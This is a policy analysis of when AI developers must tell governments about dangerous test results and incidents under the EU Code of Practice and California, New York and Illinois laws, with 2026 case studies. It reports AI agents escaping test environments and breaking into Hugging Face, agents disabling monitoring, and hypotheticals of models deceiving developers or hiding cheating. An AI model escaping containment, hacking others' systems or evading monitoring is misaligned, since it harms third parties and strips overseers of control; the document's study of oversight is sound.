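None of the Code's ten commitments requires a company to tell the AI Office that a model still in training has crossed a risk tier. However, the company's framework does give the Office some idea of when to expect a crossing. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, whether or not it plans to release that model. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

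The forecast may soon be out of date. A company must review its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is no longer following it. One of the Code's examples is a model whose capabilities have changed materially in a way that alters its risks. A surprising test result during training might therefore lead the company to review and revise its framework, and to send the Office a copy within five business days of the revision becoming final.

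But a company that had expected the crossing and prepared for it could reasonably conclude that its framework was still adequate and needed no early review. The Code also imposes a general duty to keep the framework's information, including the forecasts, up to date "as appropriate". This duty might require the company to replace an outdated forecast, but it sets no deadline.

The Code has a rule similar to a capability-triggered halt. A company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, and assess the risks again before going ahead. A company that stops training under this rule doesn't have to tell the Office that it has stopped, or why. A company that proceeds must explain its decision in the Model Report, which is due only when it puts a model on the market.

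Since a compute notice identifies the companies planning large training runs, the AI Office could ask each of them for test results at set points during training. The European Commission encourages informal cooperation during training and expects "proactive reporting" from providers of the most advanced models, and the Code requires signatories to keep detailed evaluation results that the Office can request. Regular requests would be a workable substitute for a capability notice if the Office asked often enough. If it asked in March and a model crossed a tier in April, it would learn of the change only if the company volunteered the result or the Office asked again.

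### Models used only inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It defines a provider as a company that puts a model on the market. These definitions suggest that a company could train a very large model purely for its own research without having to report anything to the Commission.

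The guidelines limit this gap in two ways. First, a company should give notice of planned training if it intends to market the model, so a model used internally for six months before release should already have appeared in a compute notice. Second, a model counts as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, a model that runs in the background of a public chatbot could count even if no customer can use it directly.

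The guidelines don't settle how this applies to a model that does an AI company's research. Such a model might write the code for the company's next product but play no part in delivering a current one. The company could argue that this is research and development, which the Act's definition excludes. An official could reply that a company whose research depends on the model couldn't supply its products without it.

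The Code requires companies to disclose some information about internal models. A company's framework must take into account the models it is developing and using as well as those it sells. Its Model Report on a released model must describe how the company has used that model, including to develop or test other models, and outline how its more advanced models may differ. An official might learn from this that a stronger model is coming. But the Model Report on the stronger model, with its test results, is due only when the company puts that model on the market, so a company that keeps the model for internal research never has to file one.

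### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the duties, so officials depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

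On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and order a model's withdrawal. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner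 responsible, had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients.

During tests that summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations' computer systems. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the attacks before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

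By November, the Commission's account was less reassuring. Virkkunen said that the companies did report incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

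The two accounts could both be true, since the companies may have promptly reported the best-known incidents while officials heard of others from journalists. One explanation, according to Virkkunen, is that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) are doing. A shorter deadline wouldn't solve that problem, because the time limit starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

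Virkkunen told ECO that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations can follow. Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, supported by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that calls for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. This seems right, particularly for test results, because the quality of a Model Report depends on which evaluations a company chose to run and how much effort it put into them.

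The Office has one source of information that doesn't depend on the companies' management. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an online tool that lets engineers, contractors and other insiders anonymously report concerns about a provider and answer follow-up questions. An engineer who believed that a model in training had become a danger to public health could use it to alert the Office, even if the company had no duty to report the test result.

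## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires companies to report incidents, publish a document at each release, and submit confidential summaries of their own risk assessments. Unlike EU law, it doesn't require them to give notice of a large training run. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow most of it.

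### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls a company that meets the 10^26 coverage test a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

A company doesn't have to notify the state when it crosses the compute threshold or the revenue line. The closest thing to a notice is the safety framework, which a company must publish on its website once it counts as a large developer. An official who sees a new framework can infer that the company has passed both figures. But one framework can cover all of a company's models, so officials can't tell from it that a new training run has begun.

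Suppose a start-up has raised billions from investors but had only $50 million in revenue last year. It finishes a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps the model for its own research. The law covers it as a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to produce a framework or risk summaries, and it doesn't have to publish a report until it releases the model. It must report to the state only if a critical safety incident happens. If its revenue for 2027 passes $500 million, it becomes a large developer in January 2028, because the threshold applies to the preceding year's revenue.

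### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All frontier developers, large or not, must report four kinds of critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

The list begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, when this results in death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, but a theft that injures nobody doesn't count. An injury would usually come from what the thief does with the model, perhaps months later and in another country, so the developer might never learn of it.

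Next is harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
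- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lost share value doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form.

These thresholds are very high. If an unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody, the developer probably doesn't have to report it under this heading, though the loose wording leaves some doubt.

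Suppose a model helps somebody make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain the outbreak after three deaths. One lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised and caused harm, and another that it never materialised because far fewer than 50 people died. A company that didn't report the deaths would therefore have a defence, though a cautious company would report them.

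The statute then lists loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. It does not define loss of control, and damage to property doesn't count here. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. An incident like that falls outside this part of the definition unless somebody is hurt. California has since sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This part of SB 53 would require a report only of those cases, if any, that injured or killed someone.

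The fourth kind of incident doesn't require any harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deceiving anyone else doesn't count, nor does deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

There is a good reason for that exclusion. Developers test for deception by building scenarios designed to get a model to mislead its overseers. If they had to report to the state each time a model did so, they would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. But the exclusion also means the state doesn't receive what may be the earliest evidence that a model can deceive its developer.

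The exclusion also seems to cover only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model switches off logging to hide that it cheated on a test of its hacking ability, the developer may have to report what happened.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves more to developers' judgment. It relies on the earlier definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model lies to its developer about having run a software test, the company has to decide whether the lie makes a disaster on that scale more likely, and two honest companies could reach different conclusions.

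Changes to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The statute's whistleblower protections keep part of a wider definition, under which the theft of model weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected, and it doesn't require the company to report anything. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defines the same term more broadly.

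### The definition applied to three cases

A company's evaluators might find, halfway through a training run, that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If nobody has stolen the weights or come to harm, and the model has not escaped or deceived anyone, the finding fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident, so the company has no incident to report. The 24-hour deadline for imminent risks doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. A half-trained model may not yet count as a "frontier model" at all, since the statute defines one as a model that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations.

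If an intruder copies the weights of a finished model at another company, California doesn't require that company to report the theft either until it discovers that someone has died or been injured as a result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the provider should report the theft itself within five days. California's approach is hard to defend, because a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft, when police and intelligence agencies could still look for the thief, and the company could hardly mistake the theft for a minor fault.

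Suppose a company's engineers use a model to write code, outside any evaluation, and it alters the monitoring records to hide actions it had no permission to take. The company must report this within 15 days of discovering it if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Something similar may already have happened. According to the state's complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That would meet the definition only if the agents used deception, rather than simply switching something off, and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

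The 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word the statute doesn't define. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define it themselves. A company could reasonably start counting when an engineer first notices strange records, or when an internal inquiry confirms what they mean.

### What an incident report contains

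The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the event, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises California, New York and Illinois for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. This matters most for deception, because officials need records of what a model did to judge whether it misled its developer. The EU's Code, by contrast, calls for a final report that analyses the causes.

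The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

California may also stop receiving some incident reports. Cal OES can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule then meets the state requirement by following it, even if the reports go only to the federal government.

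A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The bioweapons result in the first case is not an incident, but it might still reach the state in a summary that large developers must send to Cal OES, normally every three months. The summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from a company's use of its own frontier models.

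The statute sets no other requirements for the contents. The company doesn't have to name the model, list its tests, give the scores or compare them with its own capability thresholds. It could write only that it had assessed the risks of using its models internally and found them acceptable. But a separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the assessment had found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a summary that left this out might well be misleading. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

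The word "any" also matters, because a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must comply with that framework, but it writes the framework itself. Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires companies to perform particular tests.

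A result from the middle of training may fall outside the duty. If employees aren't yet using the model for their work, the company could say that the test concerned the risks of a future release, not those of internal use. A result that does belong in a summary can wait for the next one. A company that sent a summary on 1 January and completed an alarming assessment on 10 January could wait 81 days, until 1 April, to report it.

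Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of assessments of internal models, but amendments replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries.

### The transparency report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report contains mostly general information and little about danger: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

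Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in the system card, the long technical document that companies often publish with a new model. A start-up below the revenue line can leave out the risk assessments, even if its model is as capable as a larger rival's.

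A large developer can also leave out a good deal. It only has to publish summaries of its assessments, and it may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the statute doesn't require it to send that version to the state. Some redaction is sensible, since publishing a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous, but that danger is a reason to give officials the full text in confidence.

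Release here doesn't include giving an outside organisation access mainly so that it can evaluate or help develop the model. A company can therefore send a model to outside testers, receive an alarming result and continue working on the model for months without publishing anything.

Companies can also change the thresholds they measure themselves against. If a model crosses a threshold and the company decides the threshold was too low, the company can raise it. It then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification, so the model may already be on sale by the time the change is public.

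Employees can also report dangers to the government themselves. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they give the Attorney General or a federal authority information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who found the bioweapons result could therefore go to the Attorney General without waiting for the company's next summary. The law doesn't require anyone to do this. Nor does it protect contractors, who may carry out some of the testing, because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it.

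### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same two figures as California. According to Gluck, it also uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer must report to the Department of Financial Services.

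The second of these starting points matters as much as the shorter period. Suppose that on 1 June engineers find altered monitoring records that strongly suggest a model has deceived them, and an inquiry confirms the deception on 11 June. The report is due in New York on 4 June, but a company that treats the confirmation as its discovery can wait until 26 June to report in California.

New York's RAISE Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with the department, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when the information changes materially. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

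This statement comes closer than anything in SB 53 to a notice that a company has crossed the law's two thresholds. But it identifies the company and no model or training run, so it is not a compute notice. A developer that registered in 2027 could begin a training run ten times larger in 2028 without amending its statement.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It includes the 72-hour deadline and disclosure statements, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General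 receive the full report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Disclosure statement for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; January 2028 for the rest |

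An audit could reveal that a company never ran an evaluation it had promised, or that it crossed a threshold without adding the safeguards its framework required. That is better than relying on the company's summary. But with annual audits, the auditor may learn of a dangerous result many months late. And if the company's framework doesn't promise to tell the government about such results, the auditor can't report withholding them as a violation.

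Companies seem willing to accept these rules. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and published a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. Without a federal law, a large developer that wants customers nationwide has good reason to follow the strictest state rule on each point, which for incidents will mean reporting within 72 hours.

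### SB 53 after a year

Two policy institutes published assessments of SB 53 in the autumn of 2026, and both favour its general approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait, so the law has companies disclose what they know while the state decides what to do next.

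The first year has produced little that outsiders can use to judge the reporting system, because the incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and Cal OES's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027. The Carnegie group says California still has to make several decisions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. It also says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

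The group writes that the law's approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports the paper on this point. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement or a broken commitment, but SB 53 creates no inspections or regular audits that would reveal either.

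California's Attorney General's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company in November, after the Hugging Face attack had become public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim is based on SB 53. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

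In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for advice on outside evaluators and an emergency shutdown mechanism, which both resemble parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. That month he also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state registry of them.

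A panel of four experts delivered its recommendations in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would widen incident reporting, cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would need independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

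Independent testing during training would do more to close the gap than a shorter reporting deadline. A 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents wouldn't cover the bioweapons result, because that result isn't an incident. An independent tester would know about it while the company could still stop the training run. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and would have to decide whether the tester must tell the state.

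## What governments were told in 2026

The laws in force in 2026 mostly let developers decide when to tell officials about a dangerous test result. Three events that year show how officials found out in practice. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, reportedly after a warning from Amazon. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

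### What the companies have promised

A company can promise to tell officials more than the law requires. OpenAI has two documents on how it handles severe risks. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, is company policy and sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the policy and recommends safeguards.

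OpenAI wrote the newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It divides most risks into three tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. The Critical threshold in the older policy is almost identical.

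The newer framework doesn't commit OpenAI to telling a government when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI decides internally whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards before release if it isn't. It records the results in a model report and publishes details when the model launches. After an incident, staff check whether any law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", so OpenAI may contact an official voluntarily but doesn't promise to.

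The framework also provides little detail on models in training. Its risk process applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight. A partly trained model that is very good at hacking but shows no sign of evading its overseers could fall outside that process.

Anthropic rewrote its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February around Risk Reports, with procedures for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing them. In April it made two small clarifications, one of them to its threshold for models that can speed up AI research. Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

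Anthropic made a more specific commitment after its dispute with Washington in June. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the company will give its government partners pre-release access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas. It will also quickly share any jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and patterns of abuse it discovers.

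This comes closer to a capability notice, because officials' access to a model depends on what it can do. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, and access "before release" could mean months or days. A model that Anthropic kept for its own research might never qualify under that wording.

Firmer promises are possible, as some of the frameworks that Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed in 2025 show.

### Could California enforce a promise?

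SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said this would make developers publicly accountable for their commitments. In principle, a company could make a voluntary promise binding by including it in its framework.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to tell the US government within three days of concluding that a model has reached the framework's top cyber tier. The company reaches that conclusion on 1 March and has told nobody by 5 March. It has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can sue. The promise works like a legal duty to report the capability, even though no legislature has written one.

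But the company has little reason to promise to notify officials. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no specific standards for what developers disclose. A company can be penalised for failing to notify officials only if it has promised to, so a firm promise creates a legal risk that rivals can avoid by promising nothing. Lawyers will prefer OpenAI's wording because it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment to consider whether outreach was "advisable".

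The penalty applies to the framework a company publishes under SB 53, which both OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate from their main safety policy. Breaking a promise made only in the main policy or a blog post probably doesn't carry the same penalty. OpenAI's case is less clear because it describes its two frameworks as together setting out its practices, so a court might read them as one.

A company can also withdraw a promise by revising its framework and explaining why. In its February rewrite, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported.

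Even a firm promise depends on the company's own judgment about when a model has reached the threshold, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A company could study an ambiguous result for weeks before concluding anything, and the Attorney General would probably learn of the delay only from an employee. The state can legally enforce a clearly worded promise in the right document, but it would struggle to detect a breach, and the maximum penalty is small for companies of this size.

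### Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

Governments can also learn what a model can do by testing it themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both test models with developers' cooperation. OpenAI describes itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) as one of the first companies to make such voluntary agreements. Anthropic gave the US government and the UK institute access to Fable 5, one of the two models involved in the June dispute, in the weeks before its launch. Together with private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards.

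Officials with this kind of access don't have to rely on the developer's word. But a voluntary agreement lets the developer decide whether and when to share a model. Testing in the last weeks before launch can influence the release but comes too late to affect most of the training.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a further voluntary arrangement, under which developers can work with the government on the release of advanced models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, describes an early example from 26 June. Another developer, which the analysis doesn't name, had shown officials what its new models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The company called this a short-term step. Although the step was voluntary,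 the company had good reason to agree, because Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models only two weeks earlier.

The public now sees less of what the US institute finds. A few days after the executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Outsiders therefore often can't tell what the US government knew about a model, or when. A company may have told officials about a result privately even if there is no public record of it.

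### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's internal tests in early August found that Astra was much better at cybersecurity work than its predecessors. On the night of 6 August, after consulting experts, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had previously rated no model above High.

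OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and would monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also said it "will work with relevant government agencies" and some safety organisations to test the model. That statement describes a plan and doesn't show whether any agency already knew of the result.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

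OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September. By then, OpenAI had stronger evidence from expert-led tests, in which the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. According to AFP, OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

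None of the three posts names a government that OpenAI had told about the result, or gives a date for telling one. Any official could read about it on 7 August, a day after OpenAI reached its conclusion. That one-day gap is shorter than every deadline in the California, New York and Illinois laws except California's 24 hours for imminent danger.

Some officials may have known earlier. OpenAI had voluntary agreements with both institutes and would probably have warned them before announcing such a finding. In late September, The Next Web reported on the UK institute's tests of a pre-release version of Astra, which suggests that the institute had access to the model before 3 September.

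No law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about the result in August, because this kind of test result isn't a reportable incident in California or the EU. The finding might have belonged in OpenAI's next confidential summary to California, since staff were already working with Astra inside the company. If OpenAI sends these summaries at the start of each calendar quarter, the next was due on 1 October, 56 days after it reached its conclusion and four weeks after the model's release.

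The EU's rules may have required a compute notice much earlier, but not the test results. Those belong in the Model Report, which, like California's transparency report, wasn't due before release. OpenAI therefore probably had no firm legal deadline for disclosing anything about Astra's dangerous abilities before the release, 28 days after 6 August.

The wording of a capability-notice law would have affected when OpenAI had to notify the government. If the law required notice once a developer determined that a model had crossed a threshold, OpenAI's duty could have begun on 1 September, two days before release. If it required notice once a developer couldn't rule this out, the duty would have begun on 6 August, when OpenAI could still have changed how it trained the model. The earlier trigger would produce some false alarms, but it fits OpenAI's practice. OpenAI says in its framework that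 it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI has since changed its internal process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company says it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews would be natural points for a government to ask for test results, but the reviewers OpenAI names all belong to the company or its foundation.

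### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face did cause harm, so the incident-reporting rules are more relevant to it than to Astra. The agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage give the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
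| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| 31 July | European Commission officials say that OpenAI had told them before the matter became public |

OpenAI therefore linked the attack to its agents a week after it ended, and four days after the victim had made it public.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The new system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its main reinforcement learning runs. It didn't monitor every test or training run in which models used tools.

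The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the new system after the incident and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A case from September is better evidence. During training, a model exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later.

A developer that finds out this quickly could easily meet a deadline of 72 hours, or even 24. OpenAI disclosed the September escape even though it probably wasn't reportable under either California's law or the EU's Code, because it caused no known injury or serious breach.

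The European Commission probably had the strongest claim to a report on the July attack. The EU Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI's report was due by 25 July if it first suspected its agents on 20 July.

The Commission hasn't published the date OpenAI notified it. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by the time OpenAI traced it, so the officials who spoke on 31 July presumably meant that they knew before OpenAI's role became public. If so, OpenAI notified the Commission on 20 July or soon after.

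California's law was less likely to require a report. Nobody is known to have been injured, so probably only the law's provision on models that deceive their developer could have applied. There is no public record of a report to the state, but such reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have made one. OpenAI's three posts about Astra and its training pauses all mention the attack, but none records a report to a US federal agency.

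In another incident, on 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. By comparison, the Commission knew about the Hugging Face attack by 31 July, 20 days after it began.

The 84 days are counted from the access itself, so they include any time before anyone noticed it. Without knowing when the developer found out, it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting.

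The Medicare case also shows a geographical gap in the rules. If a developer's model enters another country's systems, neither California nor the EU requires the developer to tell that country's government. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in both places while Australian officials remained unaware of the incident.

Outside companies sometimes run a developer's tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a press report that US Representative Ted Lieu reposted, says Meta disclosed in the summer that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. The model had reached the internet because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly. In such a case the tester may know first, but the developer has the duty to report, so developers would need contracts that require testers to tell them immediately.

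### The order to suspend Anthropic's models

In June the US government restricted the release of an advanced AI model for the first time. It acted on information that reportedly came from another company, and no reporting law was involved.

Anthropic introduced its Mythos models in April. They were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations, which could use them to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against its use to exploit such flaws, alongside the restricted Mythos 5.

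In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed what happened next, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds details of the final day, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's public account. Times are given in Washington local time.

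| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
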